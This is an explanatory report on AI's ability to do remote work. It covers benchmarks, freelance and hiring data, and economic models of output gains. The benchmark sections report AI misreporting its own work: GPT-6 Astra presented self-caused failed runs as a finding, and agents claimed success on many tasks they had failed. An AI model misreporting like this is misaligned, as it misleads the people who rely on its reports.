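| 2.5% (October 2025) | $5 | $16 |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | $32 | $100 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $83 | $261 |

In 2025 a client with a $200 project would have had $2.66 left for checking after paying for the attempt. At $22 an hour, that buys about seven minutes, less than the judges needed on average, so the attempt wasn't worth making even though the AI cost very little. An attempt can be worth making now. If one by Fable 5.2 cost $150, the limit the testers set for Fable 5, the client would still lose money on the $200 project but could save up to $111 on the $632.60 one, before paying for checking. Most attempts should cost less than the limit. Anthropic has also cut its prices, to $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

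The calculation assumes that AI is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. In 2025 it succeeded mostly on cheap ones, and if that is still true, the savings on large projects are smaller than calculated. On the other hand, many of the freelancers' prices are several years old and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation, so a freelancer would probably charge more today.

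A system that completes fewer projects can still save a client more money. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and says it costs about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the same ratio held for freelance projects and a Fable 5.2 attempt cost $60, a figure chosen only for illustration, a GPT-6.2 Astra attempt would cost $3. If GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better than GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% automation rate, it would succeed only about half as often as Fable 5.2. On a $200 project, the client would still save more on average with GPT-6.2 Astra, about $39 compared with $23, before paying for checking.

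### Why scores on office work are so much higher

OpenAI released its own test of economically useful work, GDPval, in autumn 2025. According to Brand and Burnham, it covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output, with 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency combines two investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim.

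*Real AI Agents and Real Work*, Mollick's account of the release in One Useful Thing, describes how OpenAI ran the test. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other experts and the AI systems then did them, and a third group graded the results without knowing which were the AI's. Grading took about an hour per task, so it was much more thorough than the judging for the Remote Labor Index. The human experts won narrowly. When the AI lost, it had mostly formatted its work badly or not followed the instructions exactly. By February 2026, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the expert's in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% ties.

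Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and with APEX-Agents, a test by the recruitment company Mercor.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Origin | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts and chosen to be hard for AI |
| Typical output | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Office documents | Short text answers |
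| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Human experts | Human experts | AI, using a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Both tests count the AI's work as a success if human judges think it at least as good as the professional's, so the grading rule doesn't explain the gap between 4% and 74%. Brand and Burnham partly attribute the low score on the freelance projects to their length. The finding that longer projects were no harder for AI counts against this, as does the low score on APEX-Agents, which has the shortest tasks of the three tests.

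The two tests probably disagree mainly because they cover different types of work. AI systems are better at text than at images, sound and 3D models. The Remote Labor Index favours visual projects, because judges had to be able to inspect the work in a web browser, and it leaves out most writing. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the disagreement to the content and context of the tasks.

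GDPval's tasks are also tidier than real ones, since the AI doesn't have to find what it needs among irrelevant documents. In APEX-Agents, it has to pick out the right documents from folders that also hold files on unrelated clients. This may be one reason the best system scored only 30% on work that takes two hours. Around 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for a forecast or analysis of a period that is now past, so an AI with web access can look up what happened.

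Few remote workers design jewelry or animate products. Workers in most of the occupations Dingel and Neiman counted as fully remote, in business, law and administration, produce documents, spreadsheets and messages. GDPval is therefore closer to what most remote employees do, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to how clients commission work. A reasonable guess is that AI can already produce a good first version of most self-contained office documents but fails on most projects that combine several kinds of file. Neither score is an estimate of the share of remote work that AI can do.

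OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, a successor to GDPval with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain does not measure how close either model is to a professional, and OpenAI is grading its own products.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a separate version, GDPval-AA. In the edition that Brand and Burnham reviewed, an AI judge compared AI systems' work with each other's, not with a person's, to produce ratings like those used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second edition, more than 100 points above Fable 5. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but without human work in the comparison they can't show whether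 AI matches professionals.

### Nearly right is often not enough

Tests disagree partly because they count mostly correct work differently. Agents' Last Exam consists of long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, and its public version has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries. In the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned 73.1% and passed 42.6%. A person would probably have to correct more than half of this work, even though the credit scores alone make AI look close to finishing it.

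The tests also rank the systems differently. By OpenAI's figures, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were nearly level on this exam, 5.5 and 5.2 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 passed twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra, though the comparison isn't exact because Fable's result covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. Still, a firm can't rely on a general ranking to tell whether AI can do its work and would have to try its own tasks.

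Epoch AI has tested AI systems on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents a few of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) later tested six leading models on a wider set of tasks that Epoch's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the models against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and call the results the Epoch Automation Reports.

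The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. They warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, because the requirements it met may be the easy ones. The models did better on clearly defined tasks like programming and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment. Even with many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

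GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake when it ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed.

AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch selects them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If they remove each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The tasks also come from one small research organisation whose staff set the standard. But the test has an advantage over the larger ones, because Epoch had to decide whether it would use the work.

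### What the tests leave out

The freelancers who had completed the projects in the Remote Labor Index also supplied the briefs, and the researchers followed up when something was missing. By then it was clear what each client had wanted, and the researchers told the AI systems not to ask questions, so the test didn't measure whether the systems could find out what an undecided client wants.

The index also excludes projects that need a team or contact with the client, such as project management and tutoring. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* comes a little closer to office life because the AI has to complete a workflow across several business applications, but updating a customer's record in three programs is still much simpler than getting a colleague to send figures on time. Zapier sells software that connects such applications, so it has an interest in the subject. According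 to Hindustan Times, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best score, 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

The tests also end when the AI hands in its work. The Remote Labor Index excludes long-term roles and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents and worked for eight days on a prototype operating system that runs on a laptop. That is far longer than any of these tests, but the project started from an empty folder, whereas an employee usually inherits other people's files and has to remember what a customer agreed to months earlier.

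These tests also don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. A corrupt file and a plausible report with invented figures each count as one failure, though a client would notice the first at once and might act on the second. In one analysis that Zapier cites, AI agents reported success in 72% to 91% of the tasks they had failed, depending on the model. Those models are older, but GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of error when it misread its own experiment.

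Remote work also requires consistency. According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts and got the rest wrong at least once. An accountant with that record would have to compensate clients or might lose their job, whereas a firm that uses AI has to bear the loss or pay someone to catch the errors.

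## Are AI systems already replacing remote workers?

AI has taken over some remote work, but mostly in ways that official figures on job losses miss. Clients buy fewer small jobs from freelancers, and firms leave vacancies unfilled or stop using outside contractors. So far, firms seem to rarely dismiss employees because of AI. This evidence comes from actual use, but it is harder to interpret than a test score because nobody can observe what a firm would have done without AI.

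### Freelancers

A client can replace a freelancer with AI by not placing the next order, without having to dismiss anyone, so the effects of AI should appear sooner in freelance markets than in ordinary employment.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, the marketplace whose categories of work the Remote Labor Index uses. Each freelancer had won at least one contract in 2022, and together they completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang gave each freelancer an exposure score, the share of tasks in that line of work that a language model could help a person finish in half the time at the same quality. The score is 0.80 for legal translation, 0.20 for accounting and 0.02 for photography.

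Siddiq and Zhang then compared how contracts changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in more and less exposed lines of work. Suppose translators' contracts fell by 10% and photographers' by 3%. The 3% presumably reflects something that affected everyone, such as clients spending less, and the other 7 points are the estimate of AI's effect. In the actual data, they estimated that contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7.0% relative to an unexposed one. In the last four quarters of the data, the gap was 9.6%.

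The 7.0% is approximate. Freelancers won no contracts in more than half of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Siddiq and Zhang used the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. Their estimate works out at 14% fewer contracts for someone who would otherwise have won one in a quarter, and about 8% fewer for someone who would have won ten.

The sample also leaves out everyone who joined Upwork after 2022, so some of the missing contracts may have gone to newcomers. In a study of 312,143 freelancers on a leading platform, described by Knowledge at Wharton, total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT's release while many new freelancers joined. But Siddiq and Zhang also couldn't see anyone who had closed their account by March 2026. If translators closed their accounts more often than photographers, the true decline is larger than their estimate.

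Clients also seem to give less weight to freelancers' profiles, credentials and ratings. Before ChatGPT, freelancers who were strong on these measures won many more contracts than others. In the most exposed category, this advantage shrank by a further 6.2% relative to an unexposed category, and by 10.3% in the last four quarters. Demand also shifted toward freelancers with lower hourly rates in those quarters, although the shift over the whole period is too small to distinguish from chance. A cheap freelancer with a language model may now produce work nearly as good as an expensive one's. That would be augmentation, and expensive freelancers would lose business even though AI had not replaced anyone outright.

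Earlier research found a larger effect on job postings. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, postings for easily automated work fell by 21% relative to postings for manual work, in a sample of 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023. Postings and contracts measure different things because clients leave some posted jobs unfilled.

Small jobs have declined most. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced clients' activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025. Writing jobs fell by 32%, IT and networking jobs by 27% and translation jobs by 20%. In the first half of 2026, postings for beginners fell by 29.3%, compared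 with 19.1% for all postings.

Spending fell by much less than the number of postings. Upwork's total volume was down only about 4% in the second quarter of 2026, at $966 million, and spending per active client reached a record, so most of the lost postings were probably small. Spending fell more on Fiverr, a rival marketplace. Its active buyers fell from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in the year to September 2026, while average spending per buyer rose 12.9% to $373, which implies a fall of about 18% in total spending.

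None of these figures measures how much of the decline is due to AI, and other causes can be larger. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the number of self-employed people in the Netherlands fell by 62,000 in a year, mostly because of stricter checks on firms that treat employees as freelancers.

### What Upwork and OpenAI found

In *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study published on 10 November 2026, Upwork and OpenAI found that demand is moving between types of freelance work and that clients ask for AI in more types of work. AI-related projects also have larger budgets and take more hours.

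Both companies benefit from people believing this. Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, and it needs to persuade investors that AI will bring in business. OpenAI sells the AI that might replace those freelancers. The two are also partners. OpenAI's *Upwork puts AI to work, uniting team members, operations and product development* calls Upwork an "OpenAI shop", and since April 2026 people have been able to search for Upwork freelancers inside ChatGPT (Yeung 2026, *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers*). Siddiq and Zhang work at UCLA's business school and have no obvious commercial stake, though researchers generally find it easier to publish an effect than the absence of one.

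The joint finding about budgets may well be correct, but it doesn't contradict Siddiq and Zhang's. AI-related projects could grow while ordinary translation and copywriting shrink by more. In contrast to the finding of larger budgets, Upwork (2026) reported in July that pay per contract for creative work with generative AI fell by 13% in a year, while the number of contracts rose by 90%. This implies that freelancers' total earnings from such work rose by about 65%, from a small base. According to IT Business Net, all AI-related work on Upwork comes to roughly $330 million a year, less than 9% of the platform's volume.

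Upwork lowered its forecast of 2026 revenue from $760–790 million to $730–750 million after the first quarter. Its chief executive, Hayden Brown, describes the change in its customer base as "an expansion, not a replacement", according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, but for now the new work does not seem to be making up for the work Upwork has lost.

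### Work that people used to hand to colleagues

In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults about ten common office tasks. Twenty percent said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor (*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI*, 2026). Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7% and maintaining records at 5.3%.

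The 20% is a share of workers, so it doesn't measure how much work moved to AI. A manager who used to ask an analyst for one chart a month counts the same as one who used to keep three analysts busy. Ipsos asked the people who delegate work, so the survey doesn't show what happened to the analysts, who may have more time for something else.

In most cases AI helps with only part of a task. Even in software design, where people use it most, only 10% of those who do the task let AI do all or nearly all of it. Respondents said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and 53% of those where it did most or all. About one in six AI-assisted tasks now takes longer than before.

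Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. This is encouraging, because the saving in the accountant example depended mostly on how long checking took. But people may also be accepting work they haven't checked carefully, and Epoch didn't measure quality.

People may be giving ChatGPT some work that they would otherwise have asked someone in another occupation to do. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* classifies 38.5% of ChatGPT use as specific to some occupation, and nearly half of that is for tasks outside the user's own occupation. For example, a marketing manager who has ChatGPT write a small script no longer needs to ask a developer. The developer keeps their job, but the firm may not need to hire another one.

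### Firms hire less before they dismiss

Three Anthropic economists, Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, held 66 interviews at 58 American companies, from dental practices and hauliers to law firms and investment funds, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Only two of the companies reported that someone had lost their position because automation eliminated the job entirely. Five others dismissed people who refused to use AI, while ten hired people because of AI, mainly for IT support and to introduce the technology. But two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Six AI start-ups estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many employees without it.

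All 58 companies were Anthropic customers and the sample wasn't random, so these shares don't apply to American business in general. The estimates of what firms would have done without AI are also guesses by people who had chosen to buy it.

Contractors fared worst, with nine companies cutting back on them, including developers, customer service agents, lawyers and administrative staff. One financial company let go well over 100 foreign data processors and developers. Firms had already outsourced most of this work, often to other countries, so someone had already written down what the job was and what a finished result looked like. That also makes the work easy to describe to an AI system. The interviews support Bloom's warning in 2023 that remote workers in countries such as India and the Philippines were more exposed than those in America. American employment statistics would miss job losses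 among workers abroad.

An OECD survey of employers found no sign of mass dismissals. According to Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that don't, and 39% of the AI users had added staff. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so AI could still have reduced hiring despite these figures. Among firms that shrank because of automation, 38% had only paused hiring, 28% had only dismissed people and 31% had done both.

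### Are young workers losing out?

If firms respond to AI mostly by hiring less, new graduates should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who conducted Stanford's "Canaries" research on AI and jobs, reported in August 2026 that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

AI may not be the cause of the gap. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022 and then stopped when interest rates rose, and a hiring freeze always hurts people without a job most. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, are ones where firms had hired too many people.

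Swedish researchers dealt with part of this problem by comparing occupations within the same employer. They found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen relative to other occupations, with no such fall among older employees, according to Dagens PS's *AI:s framfart märks redan i Sverige*. The fall therefore can't be explained by exposed workers happening to work for struggling firms, but it could still reflect overhiring, as when a healthy bank hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and has needed fewer since.

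French data on vacancies show a similar decline, but for workers of all ages. Coface, a credit insurer, and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs compared vacancies registered with the French public employment service before and after ChatGPT. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% weaker growth in vacancies since late 2022 among occupations in the same sector. The figure was 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden. Jobs that required more than four years' experience were affected about as much as jobs for beginners.

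The Swedish and French results can both be right because they measure different things. A firm that stops replacing people who leave will advertise fewer jobs at every level. Its experienced employees keep their jobs, so their employment falls only slowly, while young people depend on new vacancies. A hiring freeze unrelated to AI would have the same effect.

Timing is the best clue to the cause, but it is ambiguous. In France, exposed and less exposed occupations followed similar paths before ChatGPT. The gap opened in the third quarter of 2023 and has widened since, as one would expect if AI were the cause. But few firms could have handed much work to AI in 2023, and even in 2025 AI failed almost all of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The early part of the gap therefore probably has another explanation, such as interest rates or employers anticipating what AI would soon be able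 to do. AI may account for more of the later part. Coface and the observatory don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

### Why counts of AI layoffs are weak evidence

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a Challenger, Gray & Christmas count cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so these cuts would be about 1% of the total for those six months.

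The count depends on what companies choose to tell the public. A firm that hired too many people or lost customers has a reason to blame AI, because investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. Other firms may avoid mentioning AI to keep their staff calm. The count also misses the most common responses in the interviews, such as leaving a vacancy unfilled or dropping an overseas contractor.

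Some job cuts are hard to classify even with honest reporting. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, cut about a quarter of its own staff in May 2026. If AI had reduced demand for small freelance jobs, it may have caused the layoffs without being able to do any of those employees' work.

The Center for AI Safety estimates lost wages in each state by multiplying the job cuts that companies attribute to AI by average salaries. It acknowledges that this leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work. The estimate is therefore closer to the total pay for those reported cuts than to what workers have lost because of AI.

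### More use than results

AI use is rising faster than its measurable benefits. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a Census Bureau survey. Adoption was higher in McKinsey's survey of the same month, which covers larger firms. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

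Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that most firms had so far seen little measurable impact from AI. Bloom, a member of Upwork's advisory council, reported this in the company's July release and suggested that the benefits were concentrated in complex work where people add judgment.

In software, large gains on one task can shrink before they reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Besides writing code, someone still has to decide what to build, check that the code works and persuade people to use it.

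The Anthropic interviews add some less technical reasons. Building a good AI workflow requires help from experts, who are reluctant to build their own replacements. Some firms bought AI software that newer models made obsolete within months. Employees don't always tell their managers how much time they save. One manager complained that workers were using ten spare hours a week to walk their dogs. Those workers are better off, but if they produce the same amount and the firm still records 40 hours, their measured productivity doesn't change.

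### What AI earns compared with what remote workers earn

Another way to judge how far AI has replaced remote workers is to compare what customers pay for AI with what employers pay for remote work. US wages and salaries total roughly $13 trillion a year. By Dingel and Neiman's 46% estimate, people who could do their whole job from home earn about $6 trillion of that. If pay were instead proportional to Barnett's 34% of tasks, remote work would account for about $4.4 trillion.

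Revenue is much less certain. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, though a report in mid-August had put it a little above $40 billion. Revenue seldom grows that fast in under seven weeks, so the two figures may not count the same things. The table therefore uses both OpenAI figures, adding Anthropic's $65 billion to each.

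| Combined revenue | Share of $6 trillion | Share of $4.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $105 billion | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| $135 billion | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The two labs' combined revenue equals about 2% to 3% of US pay for remote work. Much of that revenue comes from other countries and from personal use, so the share of US remote pay that has moved to the labs is smaller. But the total leaves out Google and other sellers of AI.

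Comparing AI spending with workers' pay can understate how much of the work AI does, because AI is usually cheaper than a person. If customers spent the whole $135 billion on replacing American remote workers, at a tenth of what the workers cost, it would replace $1.35 trillion of their pay, more than a fifth of the $6 trillion total. A change that large would be obvious in the employment figures, but they don't show one. Most of the money must therefore be going to something else, such as helping people who keep their jobs or doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

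Judging by the same figures, AI's effect would be hard to find in national productivity statistics. If all $135 billion came from American firms and they got work worth three times what they paid, that work would be worth about $400 billion, or 1.3% of an economy of roughly $31 trillion. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, it would add less than half a percentage point to annual output growth, and the true contribution is probably smaller because many customers are abroad. Labour productivity growth often varies by more than a full point from one year to the next. Economists could easily miss an effect of this size, as they did for years with computers, and a good year for productivity would not show that AI was responsible.

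## How much would output rise if remote work were automated?

Estimates of how much AI will add to economic output range from under 1% to more than thirtyfold. The low estimates come from economists who ask how much cheaper AI will make some of the tasks people already do. The high estimates assume that AI could give the economy a hundred times as much remote work as it has today. Even people who accept that assumption get widely different answers, because it is unclear how useful the extra computer work would be without more people to build houses and look after patients.

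### Barnett's model

Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI addresses the question most directly. He divides all work into remote work and everything else, and combines the two in a formula that economists often use to describe a whole economy:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the number of remote workers, N is the number of other workers, and A is a multiplier for the general level of technology. α is the weight of remote work. Barnett sets it at 0.34, his estimate of the share of tasks that people could do remotely. If we set today's R, N and A to 1, today's output is also 1, and α is the share of income that remote work earns.

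The last symbol, ρ, determines how well one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If the price of remote work falls 10% while the price of other work stays the same, firms with σ = 0.5 use about 5% more remote work for each hour of other work, so remote work takes a smaller share of their spending. At σ = 1 the share stays the same. With σ = 2 they use about 20% more, and the share grows.

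Barnett illustrates low and high values with farming and textiles. In many pre-industrial societies, farming made up most of the economy. Machines made food cheap, but people can only eat so much, and farming is now 1–2% of US output, so further improvements in farming add little to total output. In Britain during the industrial revolution, powered looms and spinning machines made cloth cheap, but the textile industry's share of the economy grew, so each further improvement added more to total output. But Britain exported a lot of that cloth, and the world as a whole can't export, so textiles may be too optimistic a precedent for AI.

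### A hundred times as much remote work

Barnett supposes that AI multiplies the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, and that about half of the displaced people move into other work. Out of every 100 workers, 34 are remote at the start and 66 are not. If 17 of the 34 move, 83 people do other work, and N rises from 1 to 83/66, or 1.258. With R at 100 and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

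Y = 1 / (0.34/100 + 0.66/1.258) = 1 / (0.0034 + 0.5248) = 1.89

With σ = 1, ρ is 0 and we can't use the formula directly, but as ρ gets close to 0 the result gets close to R^0.34 × N^0.66. That is 4.79 × 1.16, or 5.6. With σ = 10, ρ is 0.9 and

Y = (0.34 × 100^0.9 + 0.66 × 1.258^0.9)^(1/0.9) = (21.45 + 0.81)^1.111 = 31

| σ | Output compared with today | Remote work's share of income |
|---|---|---|
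| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 0.6% |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 34% |
| 10 | 31 times | 96% |

At σ = 0.5, remote work becomes so cheap that almost all income goes to people doing other work, as happened with farming. At σ = 10, remote work makes up nearly the whole economy.

A larger remote share also raises output, but by much less. If we use Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages in place of Barnett's 34% of tasks, and half of the displaced workers move into non-remote work, N rises to 77/54, or 1.426. At σ = 0.5, output is then 1/(0.0046 + 0.3787), or 2.6 times today's.

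The number of AI workers affects output much more when σ is high. At σ = 0.5, output is 1.79 times today's with ten times as much remote work, 1.89 times with a hundred times as much, and 1.90 times with a thousand times as much. At σ = 10, going from a hundred to a thousand times as much remote work raises output from 31 to about 300 times today's.

In the cautious case, much of the gain comes from displaced workers moving into other jobs. At σ = 0.5, output would be 2.3 times today's if all of them found other work, but only 1.5 times if none did.

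Barnett thinks 0.5 is unrealistically pessimistic. He considers a tenfold expansion of the US economy probable and does not rule out a hundredfold one. Over ten years, the 1.9 in the table would mean growth of about 6.6% a year, and a tenfold expansion about 26%.

### What the model leaves out

The formula includes only workers. Real firms also need capital such as buildings, vehicles and machines, whose owners earn roughly a third of all income. If we add capital with a weight of one third, keep σ at 0.5 and hold the amount of capital fixed, output rises to 1.46 times today's level instead of 1.89. If capital grows as fast as output, the figure returns to 1.89. So Barnett's result depends on building all the extra clinics and workshops where the displaced office workers would be useful, which would take years.

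The formula also leaves out the cost of running the AI workers. In a footnote, Barnett estimates that running ten billion of them continuously would take the equivalent of about 250 million H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip, working at maximum efficiency. He thought the world might have that much computing power in the early 2030s. Whether anyone would pay to use it this way depends on σ.

If an hour of remote work is worth $50 today, then at σ = 0.5 one more hour would be worth less than two cents once the economy had a hundred times as much remote work. Firms would stop buying long before that. If AI remote work cost $5 an hour, they would buy about 5.4 times as much remote work as today. Output would be 1.7 times today's, or about 1.5 times after subtracting the cost of the AI. At σ = 10, one more hour would still be worth about $45 after the hundredfold increase, so firms would keep buying.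 A hundredfold increase in remote work is therefore plausible only if σ is fairly high or AI becomes almost free.

Barnett thinks the formula is conservative in one respect. In it, doubling inputs only doubles output, but he thinks larger economies have historically also produced more inventions and so become more productive. AI could add to this productivity growth over time by doing research.

### How well can remote work replace other work?

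Barnett's main evidence about the size of σ comes from the pandemic. US output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, from $20.9 trillion to $19.1 trillion a year, while about a third of workers switched to working from home. Many economists had expected a deeper fall, and much of the fall could be due to the millions of people who had stopped working altogether. Barnett infers that remote work can easily replace in-person work. He got σ = 12.9 when he fitted his formula to US data since 2008, though he warns that the number is not robust.

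The pandemic is a poor test of σ for two reasons. First, an accountant who moved from the office to her kitchen table did the same accounts, so remote work as defined above neither increased nor replaced in-person work such as plumbing. Second, a doctor who saw patients by video instead of in a clinic came closer to replacing in-person work with remote work, but Barnett acknowledges that the care may have been worse in ways the output figures missed.

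The changes were also too small to estimate σ from. If in-person work fell by 15% and remote work stayed the same, output would fall by 10.4% at σ = 0.5 and by 9.9% at σ = 10, according to Barnett's formula. That half-point difference would be hard to detect even with perfect statistics, and the pandemic statistics were far from perfect.

Barnett considers another explanation for why output held up during the pandemic: a very large share of tasks may always have been possible to do from home, and people had been going to the office for a small gain in productivity. He replies that his conclusion still holds, because AI could then take over more work. He is right that the effect would still be large. If 60% of work were remote and σ were 0.5, output would reach 4.3 times today's. But that is only about a seventh of the 31 times shown in the table for σ = 10, and adding more AI workers would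 hardly increase it.

His other evidence comes from studies of skilled and unskilled workers, because remote jobs often require a degree. He cites a review of 682 estimates, most of them between 1 and 3. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others, the review concluded that the true value was probably near 4. The published version, by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024), also gives a mean of 4, with a lower bound of 2. At σ = 4, Barnett's formula gives an output 26 times today's.

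In an earlier working paper, however, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues corrected 729 estimates for publication bias and measurement problems and put the American figure at 0.6 to 0.9. At those values, output would rise to 2.3 to 4.4 times today's level. The same four economists, using much the same studies, got answers above or below 1 depending on how they made the corrections. Behar (2023), in *The elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor in developing countries*, found values around 2 for poorer countries, or 1.7 to 1.8 after allowing for how the economy adjusts over time.

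Skill is also a rough proxy for whether a job can be done remotely. Surgeons and nurses are highly trained but have to work in person, while a call-centre agent may have no degree and work entirely by computer. The studies also measure the effects of gradual changes in the proportion of graduates, so they can't show what would happen if the supply of one kind of work grew a hundredfold.

Barnett bases his lower bound of 0.5 on a comparison with food, which is hard to replace with anything else. He calls it the most pessimistic case he can think of, but some growth economists start from lower values.

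### Savings on tasks people already do

Another group of estimates hardly uses σ. If a bakery spends 10% of its costs on invoicing and a new program makes invoicing 20% cheaper, the bakery's total costs fall by 2%. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, shows that for small improvements this arithmetic also holds for a whole economy with competitive markets, however complicated the trade between firms.

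Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated the gain as

gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimated that AI could do about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that 23% of these would be worth automating within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He assumed AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, the average from two early experiments in customer service and professional writing. Since labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, their total cost would fall by 14.4%. The productivity gain is then 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over a decade, which is less than 0.07% a year.

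Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, repeated the calculation for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. He expects AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. He starts from 40% of the economy instead of Acemoglu's 20%. Both use the same classification of tasks, but Arnon includes tasks where AI could do between half and nine tenths of the work, which Acemoglu leaves out.

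Arnon applies the same 23%, so AI affects just under 10% of the economy at first. He expects that share to grow to about 15% over two decades, and the saving in labour costs to rise from 25% to 40%. If labour earns 60% of the income from the affected tasks, the long-run gain is 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 3.6%, close to his figure for 2075.

The 23% is an imperfect fit for remote work because it comes from a study of when firms would save money by building computer vision systems to inspect things by camera. Building such a system for one bakery can cost more than it saves. This is less of a problem for a language model that millions of customers already use, so the true share is probably higher.

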